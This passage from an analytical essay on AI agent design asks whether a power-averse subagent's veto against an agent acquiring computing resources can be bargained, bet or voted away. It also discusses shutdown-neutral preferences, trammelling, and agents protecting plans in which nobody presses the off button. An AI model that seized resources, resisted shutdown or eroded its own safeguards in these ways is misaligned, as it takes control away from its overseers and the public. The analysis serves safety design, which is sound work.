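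The veto still affects the weights. Restraint averages 2.19 without a contract and won't accept less, which rules out policies such as taking broad access whenever it is offered. Under the Nash solution, each delegate's weight is proportional to one divided by its gain over the disagreement point, so a better disagreement point gives a delegate a larger weight. Here Task gains 1/12 and Restraint gains 1/6, which again gives Task a weight of 2 and Restraint a weight of 1.

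But once the delegates have settled on a policy, the veto only affects how much Task must gain to make up for Restraint's losses. With weights of 2 for Task and 1 for Restraint, a gain of half a unit for Task makes up for a loss of one unit for Restraint. The same weights would favor Expand, the policy of taking over the data centre, if Task scored it at 8, as Health and Climate did, and Restraint scored it at −6. The weighted sum would be 10, compared with 0 for waiting. A stronger veto might increase the gain required, but that gain remains finite unless Task's weight is zero. When the agent has finitely many policies to choose from and mixes them by lottery, any efficient policy can be given weights that are all above zero.

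This result assumes that each delegate has a numerical utility and cares about its average, that the delegates agree about probabilities, and that they choose a whole policy at once. It also assumes they can use lotteries. In the earlier example with gains of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), the last option is efficient if the agent can't toss a coin, although no weighted sum selects it. Finally, the delegates must reach an efficient policy. A.H.'s rule of maximising the expected product doesn't guarantee this, which gives the delegates a reason to get rid of the rule.

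An absolute prohibition can't be a term in the weighted sum because no numerical utility can represent it. Suppose Restraint scored audited access at 3, patchwork at 2 and broad access at −1,000,000. It would still prefer audited access with a one-in-two-million chance of broad access to a guarantee of patchwork. The same would be true of any other finite score for broad access, if the chance were small enough. A delegate with an absolute prohibition on broad access would refuse at any chance above zero.

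Even so, such a delegate might sign the contract. Suppose Restraint's first priority is to minimize the chance of broad access, and it considers everything else only to break ties. The contract in the last row of the results leaves that chance at 9 in 27 and replaces some patchwork access with audited access, so Restraint accepts. It would refuse only if the chance of Task's waiver were below 2/3. The prohibition stops the other delegates from making broad access more common, but Restraint still gives up its veto on particular moves to broad access. To prevent that, the designer would have to prohibit Restraint from consenting to those moves at all.

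### Conditions for the contract

The contract assumes that Task and Restraint agree about how often each offer will come. If they disagree, there may be no pair of chances that they both find attractive, though the disagreement may make other deals possible, such as bets.

The delegates also need a way to enforce the contract. When the agent has broad access and an offer of audited access arrives, Task would rather use its veto. If nothing prevents this, Restraint will expect it and refuse to sign. People solve this problem with courts or by dealing with one another repeatedly. Delegates inside a program may find it easier, because they can write the contract into the agent's decision rule so that Task no longer has a veto to use.

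A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* mentioned two other obstacles. Contracts may take resources to draw up, and people who keep their valuations private sometimes fail to trade even when both would gain, as the economists Myerson and Satterthwaite proved for a buyer and a seller. A designer might try to exploit the second obstacle by hiding the delegates' utility functions from one another, but each delegate could probably learn a lot by watching how the others vote. Secrecy would also hinder deals that the designer wants.

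Another commenter pointed out that the argument seems to work only for changes the agent can reverse, since two people can't, for example, take turns being dead. This matters for Restraint because lasting control of a data centre may be hard to give up. If the agent can never go back from broad access, Task's waiver is worthless. Restraint would average 2.00 if it waived its own veto, so it wouldn't sign.

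The delegates can get around this by making the deal earlier. Suppose Task agrees that the agent will turn down broad access if that is the first offer, and Restraint waives its veto on going from patchwork to broad access, as before. The agent then ends up with broad access in 8 of 27 runs, and Task averages 2.22 and Restraint 2.33. Both gain, even though broad access is permanent once the agent has it. Irreversibility protects the veto only if it takes effect before the delegates can negotiate.

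The delegates in the worked case are also inconsistent. They look ahead when they sign the contract, but without it they judge each offer only by its immediate effect. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this and suggest two explanations. The foresight may come from somewhere else, such as a designer or a training process. Or the delegates may always look ahead, and value each form of access partly for what it might lead to. In that case, those values would change as offers ran out or new information arrived, so the contract would have to be a policy rather than a fixed ranking.

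The first possibility should worry a designer who relies on a veto. If the agent is rewarded during training according to both delegates' scores, it could learn to accept broad access in place of patchwork simply because that scores better on average, even if the delegates are too short-sighted to negotiate.

Finally, Restraint might dislike making deals, or dislike leaving decisions to chance. A commenter raised this as a reason why delegates might not merge into a single maximiser. In the worked case, the most Restraint can gain from any contract without making Task worse off is about 0.28, so it won't sign if its dislike is greater than that. But if every other utility in the example were ten times larger, the dislike would have to exceed about 2.8 to prevent a deal. The other delegates can therefore compensate Restraint for any finite dislike of deals if the stakes are large enough.

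### Acting on incomplete preferences without a contract

Wentworth and Lorell wrote their essay partly in response to Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who had proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI agents accept shutdown. If an agent has no preference about when people switch it off, it has no reason to resist them. But if such agents tend to complete their preferences, they may come to prefer staying on.

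Incomplete preferences can look as if they came from a committee even when they didn't. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* drops the completeness axiom from a standard set of axioms for rational choice. The resulting preferences correspond to a set of expected utilities instead of a single one. The set is convex, so it contains every weighted average of its members.

Thornley replied in a comment that the contract argument depends on a short-sighted veto, and that an agent with incomplete preferences could follow a better rule. Under this rule, which Thornley calls the *Caprice Rule*, the agent compares whole sequences of trades. It rules out a sequence if another is at least as good according to all the agent's utility functions and better according to at least one, then chooses arbitrarily from the rest.

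Suppose the agent has patchwork access and knows it will be offered broad access and then, if it accepts, audited access. Under the veto, Restraint blocks the move to broad access and the agent stays with patchwork. Under the Caprice Rule, the agent has three plans: keep patchwork, take broad access and keep it, or take broad access and then switch to audited. Both delegates prefer the third plan to the first, so the agent rules out keeping patchwork. It still has no preference between broad and audited access, but it avoids the bad result without a contract.

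This answers the claim that incomplete preferences always lead to missed gains. It is much less useful to a designer who wants to preserve a veto, because the agent may now choose to keep broad access, which would give Restraint 1 instead of the 2 its veto guaranteed. The designer could let Restraint veto any whole plan it likes less than patchwork, and audited access would then be the only choice. But when the agent doesn't know which offers will come, the last row of the results is also a whole plan, and Restraint prefers it to the arrangement without waivers.

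Wentworth's first answer was that agents rarely know which trades are coming. An agent considering broad access might not know whether it will later be offered audited access. He thought Thornley's examples relied on small decision trees, which implicitly give most trades zero probability.

Thornley extended the rule to cover uncertainty. If there is a 40% chance that audited access will be offered later, and the agent plans to take it, then accepting broad access is worth 2.6 on average to Task and 1.8 to Restraint, compared with 1 and 2 for patchwork. Neither choice is better for both delegates, so by Thornley's definition neither is a mistake.

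Another commenter thought that staying with patchwork would still be a mistake, because in one case the agent ends up with something worse than it could have had, and in the other it can't compare the two results. Thornley answered that this way of judging choices goes round in circles. Imagine a person who can't rank a career in music against one in accounting, even if the salary in either changes by a dollar. A coin toss decides what the person gets from each of these options:

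| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Music | Music |
| 2 | Music, $1 less | Accounting, $1 more |
| 3 | Accounting | Accounting |
| 4 | Accounting, $1 less | Music, $1 more |

By the commenter's standard, option 1 beats option 2, because it is better on heads and the two can't be compared on tails. For similar reasons, option 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1. Thornley seems right that an agent with incomplete preferences can rationally reject this standard.

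Wentworth's other point is harder to answer. In Thornley's examples, the agent is indifferent between keeping its incomplete preferences and completing them, so nothing makes it keep them. Thornley agreed that this was still a problem. Training the agent to want to keep its current pattern of preferences might solve it, but Thornley was reluctant to rely on that.

### Whether repeated choices complete the preferences

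*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops the same line of reply. Petersen's agent looks ahead, considers the plans that are acceptable now, and may follow any that wasn't strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proved that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it can foresee, and extended the result to choices under uncertainty. On Petersen's account, Wentworth and Lorell reached the opposite conclusion because their agent looks only one step ahead and keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative.

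A rule that refers to past options might still close the gaps in an agent's preferences as it makes more choices. Petersen calls this *trammelling* and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent can foresee its possible choices. If a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, even though the mule never preferred hay to water.

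When the agent meets choices it hadn't foreseen, trammelling is possible but limited. It doesn't occur if the choices involve no new outcomes. If they do, the limit depends on how many groups the outcomes fall into, where the agent can compare outcomes within a group but not between groups. The agent always remains free to choose among at least as many outcomes as there are groups. Petersen proved these limits for decisions without chance events, but notes that the argument about foreseen choices is conceptual and not a formal proof.

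Wentworth replied that this solves the problem only by definition. For an off switch, it doesn't matter that the agent could have chosen a different plan at the start. If it picks a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then protects that plan from the people around it, it behaves like an agent that wants the button left alone. Its preferences have become complete at the first step instead of gradually.

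Wentworth also described such an agent as two subagents, one for worlds in which people press the button and one for worlds in which they don't. The two might trade, so that the agent sometimes causes a press and sometimes prevents one. Petersen answered that the results concern a single agent, not a group of subagents, but accepted that collusion looked like the main initial obstacle to building an agent with incomplete preferences out of subagents. Even if Petersen is right about single agents, Restraint is a delegate in a group of subagents. Task and Restraint each have their own utility, and the contract raises both.

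Wentworth and Petersen did not settle whether the agent would keep its gaps in practice. Wentworth's test was whether a capable agent in a complicated environment would refuse to spend resources on influencing whether the button was pressed, while still spending them to improve the outcome whether or not it was. Petersen thought the limits on trammelling gave some reason for optimism but hadn't yet worked out how an agent that met all of Thornley's conditions would behave.

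Thornley's 2025 version of the shutdown proposal adds more of those conditions. The agent has preferences between possible futures that last equally long before shutdown, and none between futures of different lengths. To avoid being exploited, it makes a plan and sticks to it, so Thornley argues that it has no reason to complete its preferences. Suppose an agent that cares about paperclips can allow shutdown or resist it:

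| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares the two choices separately for each possible shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in both cases, so the agent allows it. Thornley concedes that such an agent might still prevent shutdown by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the only off switch.

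A designer could try the same approach with power, so that the agent has preferences only between futures in which it has equal power. No delegate would then hold a veto that the others could buy. The agent would have no reason to spend anything on becoming more powerful, which includes renting computers, so it would probably turn down Modest as well as Expand. It would also have no reason to give up something else it values to decommission the old servers.

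## Bets and renegotiation over time

Delegates that disagree about the future can bet on it, and they may stake their influence over the agent's later decisions. The power-averse delegate can lose its veto in such a bet without anyone overruling it. It can also keep the veto but lose bargaining power over time, as earlier agreements leave the other delegates with less need for its consent. Or the delegates can vote unanimously to change the rules that protect the veto.

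### Staking influence on a forecast

In the shutdown proposal, the delegates bet all their influence on whether the button will be pressed, since each is sure of winning. In a longer-running agent, much depends on how long the winner keeps control. A reader of the proposal imagined the delegates building a second agent that would permanently serve whichever of them was right about whether the button was pressed at the first moment. People are unlikely to press it that early, so the task delegate would nearly always win, and the new agent would have no reason to leave the button working. The original version avoids this because it allows only one chance to press the button.

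Most disagreements are less extreme. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what an efficient policy looks like when the parties hold different beliefs. In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 27, so both prefer this policy even though neither cares about the color itself.

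No fixed weights produce this policy. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if her weight is below 1/3, and otherwise cuts it in half, whatever color it sees. Critch's efficient policy instead maximises:

(Alice's weight × the probability she gave to what the robot has seen × her expected utility) + (the same for Bob)

Each expected utility uses that person's own beliefs. The extra factor comes from how Alice judges the policy beforehand. She multiplies the probability of each thing the robot might see by the utility she would then expect, and adds up the results. What the robot does after seeing red affects only the red term, which is already multiplied by her probability of red. If Alice and Bob agree about the probabilities, the factor is the same for both, so the weights stay fixed, as they did in the contract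 over data.

### Three harmless expansions

Suppose Task and Restraint start with equal weights, and the agent makes a series of small expansions. Task gives each expansion a 0.9 chance of proving harmless, and Restraint gives it 0.5. After three harmless expansions, Task's weight has been multiplied by 0.9³, or 0.729, and Restraint's by 0.5³, or 0.125. Restraint's share is then 0.125/0.854, or about 15%.

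| Results so far | Restraint's share of the weight |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One harmless | 36% |
| Two harmless | 24% |
| Three harmless | 15% |
| Three harmless, then one harmful | 46% |
| One harmful | 83% |

Suppose the agent can also buy a second data centre, worth 4 to Task and −6 to Restraint, or retire its old servers, worth −8 to Task and 7 to Restraint. With equal weights, both options score below zero, so the agent does neither. It buys the data centre after one harmless expansion and retires the servers after one harmful expansion.

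The delegates could write this down as a contract. Restraint waives its veto on the purchase if the first expansion proves harmless, and Task waives its veto on retiring the servers if it doesn't. By their own forecasts, Restraint expects to gain 0.5 units, because it considers a loss of 6 and a gain of 7 equally likely, and Task expects to gain 2.8. If they shared a forecast, they would not both sign, because Restraint expects to gain only if the chance of a harmless result is below 54%, and Task only if it is above 67%.

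Restraint has to give up its veto before the result is known, because afterwards it would rather block the purchase. It does so willingly because it expects the first result to raise its share of the weight to about 60% on average, while Task expects that share to fall to about 40%. Even if its share were down to 15%, Restraint would expect the next result to bring it back to 27% on average.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that works this way. It moves around a simulated frozen lake on behalf of two parties. One party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that a fifth of moves slip in the wrong direction. On a lake where every move succeeded, the agent set off for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight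 successes in a row. The second party had given such a run a probability of only about 17%. On a slippery lake, the first move went wrong and the first party's weight dropped permanently to zero, because no later evidence can raise a weight of zero.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing party would judge its prospects along the way. On the lake without slips, the second party thought it had a good chance of reaching its goal until the agent changed direction. Restraint might be just as slow to notice that it was losing, since it would keep expecting a harmful expansion to restore its influence.

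### Learning or the loss of a safeguard

One could call this learning. If Restraint objects to expansion because it predicts harm, and the harm doesn't come, the agent should take Restraint's predictions less seriously. The bet also gives both delegates a reason to want the evidence, since each expects it to support its own prediction.

But the rule reduces the weight on everything Restraint values, not just on its predictions. Restraint scores the second data centre at −6 because it dislikes the agent having power, and three harmless expansions are no evidence about that. The agent behaves as though one hidden fact determined both how the world works and whose values are correct. Critch acknowledges that mixing "is" and "ought" like this is often considered a mistake. The rule is efficient because the parties agreed to bet, but winning the bet is no evidence that a party's values are better.

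A designer would probably worry most about harm that comes late. Suppose expansions are harmless until the agent controls a large share of the computing in some market, and dangerous after that. Restraint could be right about the danger and still lose nearly all its influence beforehand. If it keeps giving each expansion a 0.5 chance of harm, its share of influence falls to about 0.3% after ten harmless expansions, and a harmful eleventh would raise that share only to about 1.4%.

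Better forecasting would prevent much of this. If Restraint predicted that the early expansions would very probably look harmless and that trouble would start around the eleventh, it would lose nothing before then and gain a lot when trouble came. Without such a theory, Restraint would still do better by learning from results. If it starts by treating every possible rate of harmless expansions as equally likely and updates after each expansion, it still has about 21% after ten harmless ones.

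The rule is therefore hardest on a delegate that exaggerates danger. Some designers would want Restraint to do this, and might build in pessimistic forecasts as a margin of safety. This pessimism makes the agent more cautious under an ordinary veto, but once the delegates can bet, it makes the agent more cautious at first and then less and less cautious.

The agent also settles the bet on what it observes, so harm that nobody reports counts as a harmless result. This gives Task a reason to favor expansions whose effects are hard to see. If the harm can't be undone, winning the bet is of little use to Restraint. An 83% share of the weight doesn't help if the agent can no longer give up the data centre, or if the people it was meant to protect have already lost control of it.

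A designer could prevent these bets by giving all the delegates the same forecasts, so that evidence never shifts the weights. The delegates would then lose the gains from betting, and somebody would have to supply forecasts that no delegate can skew. Shared forecasts also can't work for the shutdown proposal, which relies on the delegates having different beliefs. Banning bets directly would be harder, because a bet can look like a sensible precaution. "The agent may buy a second data centre if the first runs for a year without an incident" sounds like careful testing, but it is also a forecast-dependent waiver of Restraint's veto.

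Critch mentions that a party can also lose weight by trading it for information. If Bob has seen things that Alice hasn't, she may give him more control of the machine in return for what he knows. Similarly, if Health knows more than Restraint about computing projects, Restraint might give up some of its influence over whether Expand goes ahead in exchange for an accurate forecast of Expand's effects.

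### Resources that outlast an agreement

Restraint's bargaining position can also be worse next year even if it has made no bets. Its disagreement point depends on what the agent owns as well as on what the agent does when talks fail. If the default is always to carry on as before, an agent that has acquired more computers will keep using them when talks fail, which is a worse outcome for Restraint.

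Suppose Task proposes a project worth 10 to it every year. Restraint doesn't mind the project but can veto it, and agrees if the agent scraps some old equipment. Each unit scrapped costs Task 1 and is worth 1 to Restraint. If both get nothing when talks fail, the Nash solution is to scrap 5 units. Suppose instead that an earlier agreement left the agent with computers that let Task finish part of the project, worth 4, without any new consent. Task then gains only 6 from an agreement, and the Nash solution is to scrap 3 units. If the computers let Task finish a part worth 8, the solution would be to scrap 1 unit. Restraint has the same veto in all three cases, but it gets fewer units scrapped as Task's need for its consent falls.

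Political scientists have studied the same problem between states, where land won in one settlement can support a larger army before the next. In a model by Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, one state proposes a division of territory in each period, and the other accepts it or goes to war. A war eliminates one of the two, and the proposer's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period. In the simplest case the chance equals its share. Then the proposer can take an extra slice each period of size:

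c × (1 − δ)²

c is how much the other state would lose from a war, measured in periods of holding all the territory, and δ is how much each state values a period relative to the one before. If c is 2 and δ is 0.9, the slice is 2% of the territory. A state that starts with half can take the rest in 25 periods without a war, because each slice is just small enough that the other state would lose more by fighting than by giving it up.

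The process can stop earlier if extra territory adds little to a state's military strength. With the same c and δ, if each extra 10% of the territory raises the proposer's chance of winning by only 2 percentage points, the proposer's share levels off at 75%. A sufficiently unequal start leads to the near or complete elimination of the weaker side when territory matters a lot for winning, but most starting positions lead to a rough balance when it matters less. Fearon found that this difference doesn't depend much on who makes the proposals.

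The comparison with delegates is imperfect because Fearon's proposer takes the land and leaves the other state to decide whether to fight, whereas Task can't take anything that Restraint vetoes. Task's fallback improves only through things Restraint agreed to, things the veto doesn't cover, or holdings that grow by themselves, such as a data centre whose earnings pay for upgrades. So the difference between renting and owning matters more than you would guess from the scores for Modest and Expand. Lasting control of a data centre improves Task's position in every later negotiation, while a rental that ends with its project doesn't change the next year's fallback.

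A delegate that looks ahead would consider this before consenting. In the example with the yearly project, suppose this year's version would leave Task with the computers that raise its fallback to 4, while later versions add nothing lasting. Restraint values each year at 90% of the one before. If it consents, it gets 5 units this year and 3 in each later year, worth 32 in total. If it vetoes this year's project, it gets nothing now and 5 in each later year, worth 45. Even if Task offered to scrap 10 units this year, which is all the project is worth to Task this year, Restraint would get only 37. So Restraint uses its veto, although both would be better off if the project went ahead and the agent kept scrapping 5 units a year.

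The deal fails because Task can't promise to keep offering 5 once it no longer has to. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that this mechanism explains several kinds of war. Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there are always settlements that both prefer to war. Suppose one state would win a war with probability 0.6, and a war would destroy 20% of the territory's value. It expects 0.48 from fighting, so the other side can satisfy it with 48% and keep 52%, instead of the 32% it would expect from a war. But if the first state's chance of winning rises to 0.8 later, it will want 64%. When power shifts far and fast enough, the declining side may prefer to fight while it is still strong, because the rising side can't commit to the earlier terms.

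States can sometimes get around this by bargaining over the source of the shift, for example by agreeing to abandon a weapons programme. Task could likewise agree that the agent will return the new computers when the project ends. Unlike states, the delegates could also fix the terms for every later year by writing them into the agent's decision rule. Restraint would then keep its 5 units a year however much Task's fallback improves, unless the delegates later change the rule.

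### Undoing a rule by unanimous vote

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, note that a contract containing hidden bets could help negotiations succeed, provided the parties still uphold it once they know who won. The loser will want to reopen the contract, but can't change it alone if changes require everyone's consent.

An agreement is *renegotiation-proof* if, whatever happens later, the parties would never all then prefer another available agreement. Critch's efficient policies have this property as long as every party still has some weight. After each result, the agent maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, so any other plan that was better for one party would be worse for another. For example, after three harmless expansions, Restraint would like its veto back, but Task refuses because it would lose by returning it.

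A rule that protects the veto is much less stable. Suppose the designer bans waivers, so that no delegate may agree in advance not to use its veto, but lets the delegates amend the rules by unanimous vote. In the data contract case, Task and Restraint would each get 2.19 under the ban and 2.30 with the contract. One of them can propose a single motion that repeals the ban and signs the contract. The motion has the same effects as the contract, so each would get 2.30, and both vote for it.

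The argument applies to any waiver that all the delegates want. A delegate that would lose from a waiver can refuse to sign it, so the ban matters only when every delegate would gain, and then they all vote to repeal it. The ban therefore blocks only deals that are worth less than the trouble of repealing it. If the extra vote left each delegate worse off by more than about 0.11, the data contract wouldn't be worth signing, but a contract with larger stakes would be. A further rule against repealing the ban doesn't help if the delegates can amend that rule too, because one motion can remove both.

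Restraint may even vote to lift a ban on waivers that it wanted to keep. If Restraint has only a partial veto, Health and Climate could threaten to pass proposal B, which hurts only Restraint, unless Restraint waives its veto on proposal A. A permanent ban on waivers makes this threat useless, so everyone gets 0 and Restraint is better off with the ban. But suppose the delegates can suspend the ban by unanimous vote. Once B is about to pass, Restraint would rather lose 2 from A than 5 from B, and Health and Climate would rather gain 5 each from A than nothing from B, so all three vote to suspend the ban. Health and Climate can foresee this, so they have a reason to propose B.

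If a majority can change the rules, Health and Climate can abolish Restraint's veto by two votes to one, without offering Restraint anything in return. Giving Restraint a veto over rule changes prevents this, but Restraint could still agree to a change in exchange for something else.

Restraint can be persuaded to give up its whole veto for surprisingly little. Suppose it expects that, without the veto, a proposal like Expand would pass every year and lose it 6 each time, and it values each year at 90% of the one before. Keeping the veto is then worth 60 to Restraint, so an offer to carry out Decommission once, worth 7, is far too little. But if Restraint expects such a proposal only once every ten years, the veto is worth just 6 to it, and it accepts the offer. If Health and Climate in fact intend to propose one every year, each of them gives up 2 and gets 80.

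Restraint could arrive at the low estimate by looking at the agent's history. While it has a veto, the other delegates seldom propose anything they know it will block, so the history contains few dangerous proposals. A more effective veto may therefore seem less valuable. If Restraint understood why dangerous proposals were rare, it would ask for more in exchange for its veto, but with a linear penalty there would still be some offer it would accept.

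A ban on waivers can hold only if changing it also requires the consent of someone who wouldn't gain from the waiver, such as the charity's staff.

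## Rules that stop a delegate from selling its veto

Legal systems also have to decide which rights people may sell. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three ways of protecting a right. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a *liability rule*, others may override the right without the holder's agreement if they pay compensation that a public body sets. If a right is *inalienable*, its holder can't sell it.

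So far, Restraint's veto has worked like a right under a property rule. Health and Climate need Restraint's consent, but they can get it by offering enough in return. A designer could instead use a liability rule, which would let Health and Climate override the veto if the agent retires a fixed amount of old equipment for every unit of power it adds.

Calabresi and Melamed's main argument for liability rules is that bargaining can fail even when everyone could gain. Suppose a town's 100,000 citizens would pay an average of $100 each for a park on land whose 1,000 owners value their plots at $8,000 each. The park is worth $10 million and the land $8 million, but if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, the town gets no park. A fixed price would likewise stop Restraint from holding out.

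But a fixed price also lets the agent buy any increase in power, so the designer has to get the price right. The price could include a surcharge for harm to people outside the agent, like the tax that Calabresi and Melamed consider for sales of land to polluters. If the designer values the outside harm from Expand at 10 units and Restraint loses another 6, the agent would have to retire 16 units to choose Expand, but it has only 10. Calabresi and Melamed point out that when the right price is so high that nobody would pay it, banning the sale takes less work than calculating the price.

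The same right can follow different rules in different situations. "Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" gives the example of Taney, who can sell his house to a neighbor but can't legally sell it while he is drunk, and whose house the government can take if it compensates him. Restraint, the power-averse delegate, could likewise be allowed to trade its consent to short rentals but not its consent to lasting control of equipment.

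### A wider veto with a cumulative cap

One rule is to let Restraint veto every proposal that affects its measure of power. The other delegates then can't get its consent on equipment by conceding on budgets, as they could if its veto covered only some of those proposals.

Other delegates can still win Restraint's consent with offers such as Decommission, a little at a time if necessary. A *cumulative cap* limits the total increase that Restraint can consent to, counted from a fixed date. With a cap of 2 units, Restraint may agree to Modest twice, but the program ignores its consent to a third Modest rental. The program always ignores its consent to Expand, which adds 6 units. Unlike a hard limit that the program applies before any bargaining, the cap depends on Restraint to block bad proposals that fit under it.

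The designer must decide whether retiring equipment makes room under the cap. If it does, the cap allows Expand plus Decommission, which reduces the agent's holdings by 1 unit. If it doesn't, the cap blocks that package but also counts ordinary replacements as new equipment. An agent that replaces one unit of worn-out computers a year would reach the cap after two years, and its holdings would then shrink as equipment failed. The designer could instead allow one new unit a year, but if nothing wore out, the agent would double its holdings in ten years.

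A wide veto can also block a lot of useful work, since almost any project, even a software update, changes the agent's abilities a little. The designer can exempt small changes from the veto. The other delegates would then have a reason to split large projects into small ones, so the exempt changes should still count towards the cap.

Neither the wide veto nor the cap catches power that the measure misses, such as a data centre run by an independent contractor.

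### A veto that its holder can't promise away

The holder of a *non-transferable veto* may choose whether to use it, but may not promise that choice in exchange for something. The program can enforce this rule without detecting such promises, by asking Restraint for a new vote on each final proposal and ignoring whatever Restraint agreed to earlier.

In the data contract case, Restraint could still promise to let the agent move from patchwork to broad access. But when the offer came, Restraint would rather block it, and the program would count the block. Task can foresee this, so it has no reason to give anything for the promise. The same rule prevents Restraint from selling its whole veto or staking it on a forecast, because both require it to give up a choice it will later want back.

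The rule doesn't stop Restraint from voting for a package. If a single proposal contains both Expand and Decommission, Restraint scores it +1 and can vote for it without promising anything. The designer could require a separate vote on each part that adds to the agent's power, and have Restraint score that part as if nothing else would change. Restraint would then score Expand at −6 and block it. But somebody has to decide what counts as a part. Health might describe moving the old servers' work into a new data centre as a single project, and sometimes that description would be fair.

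Unspoken exchanges are harder to prevent. Casella and Macé describe experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy in which people voted on one issue after another and everyone could see the record. Some voted against their own interests to return a favor or in the hope of receiving one. These exchanges worked only partly, since early issues passed more often than later ones.

Delegates that expect to keep dealing with one another could do better. Suppose a proposal like Expand comes up every spring and one like Decommission every autumn. Restraint lets the spring proposal pass, Health and Climate pass the autumn one, and the arrangement ends if either side doesn't do its part. Each autumn, Health and Climate could save 2 each by refusing to decommission anything, but they would lose a gain of 6 each in every later year. They would be better off refusing only if they valued each year at less than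 a quarter of the one before. A ban on promises would not prevent this arrangement, because nobody has promised anything.

The designer could stop Restraint from selling its veto by giving it no memory of how the others voted and having it judge each proposal separately. Restraint would then have no reason to let Expand pass in the spring. But it also couldn't learn from the others' behavior that, for example, Health's forecasts tend to understate how much control a project brings.

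### Sen's liberal paradox

The main objection to a non-transferable veto is that it forbids trades that every delegate prefers. It would block the data contract, for example, and the promise to shut down the older computer system in return for consent to Modest.

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) shows that no method of collective choice can satisfy two reasonable-looking principles for every possible set of preferences. The first is that at least two people should each have the final say over some personal matter. The second is that society should never choose an option if everyone prefers another available one.

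Sen's example, as retold on Econlib, concerns a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides what he reads, nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the ranking is circular.

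The charity has the same problem if Restraint decides whether the agent expands, while Health and Climate decide whether it gives up its old holdings. The scores are in the order Health, Climate, Restraint:

| | Keep the old holdings | Decommission |
|---|---|---|
| Don't expand | 0, 0, 0 | −2, −2, 7 |
| Expand | 8, 8, −6 | 6, 6, 1 |

Restraint is better off if the agent doesn't expand, whatever happens to the old holdings. Health and Climate are better off if the agent keeps the old holdings, whether or not it expands. If both sides insist on their rights, the agent waits, neither expanding nor giving up the old holdings, although all three delegates would prefer that it did both. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, Suzumura (2007) credits Fine with noticing that Sen's paradox resembles one.

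### Gibbard's waiver and Sen's answer

In 1974, Allan Gibbard proposed letting people waive their rights, appealing to a tradition of free contract in which a person's rights are "his to use or bargain away as he sees fit". Under Suzumura's formal version of the rule, before a person uses a right to block an outcome, he considers what could follow from other people's rights and from unanimous preferences. He waives the right if they could leave him with something he likes no better than the outcome he wanted to block.

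Suppose the charity's agent is about to expand and decommission its old holdings. Restraint could block the expansion, but Health and Climate would then keep the old holdings, and Restraint would get 0 instead of 1, so it waives its right. Health and Climate waive theirs too, because if they kept the old holdings, Restraint would block the expansion and they would get 0 instead of 6. Gibbard's rule therefore leads to the package that a non-transferable veto is meant to prevent.

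Gibbard proved that rights with this waiver never conflict with unanimous preferences, but the result depends on the exact wording of the rule. Kelly argued that people should waive a right only if using it could leave them worse off, not merely no better off. Suzumura proved that with this change, no method of choice can respect everyone's rights in all cases.

A waiver also needs enforcement. A commenter on Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) pointed out that the agreement between Prude and Lewd is a contract, which the state is supposed to enforce. Otherwise nothing stops Lewd from reading the book after Prude has read it. Inside an agent, the program enforces agreements, so a designer who doesn't want delegates to trade their vetoes can leave out enforcement for those trades.

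In a 1976 paper that Suzumura discusses, Sen responded to the paradox by limiting the principle of unanimity and leaving the rights alone. People can prefer something without wanting that preference to count in a collective decision. Prude may prefer reading the book himself to letting Lewd read it, and still think that Lewd's reading is none of his business. Suzumura calls people *liberal* if they want their preferences to count only where these are compatible with each other person's preferences about that person's own protected matters. Sen proved that one such person is enough to resolve the paradox, provided the rights don't already conflict with one another.

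In the charity example, this means the program would not count Restraint's preference for the package over waiting. The agent would wait, and Restraint would keep its veto. Sen (1996) noted in *Rights* that the paradox can also affect how we interpret "preference" and "unanimity". Both words need careful interpretation when the parties are delegates.

### When the veto protects people outside the agent

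Sen and Gibbard wrote about people whose rights protect their own choices. If Prude waives his right, he is the one who has to read the book. But the designer gave Restraint a veto to protect the charity's staff and the public, who may not prefer a trade even when all three delegates do.

Suppose the staff can switch off the old servers but not the data centre, so the package is worth −4 to them. If we count the staff, not everyone prefers the package, so blocking it doesn't violate Sen's second principle. A ban on selling the veto then looks less like a restriction on liberty and more like an ordinary protection for third parties.

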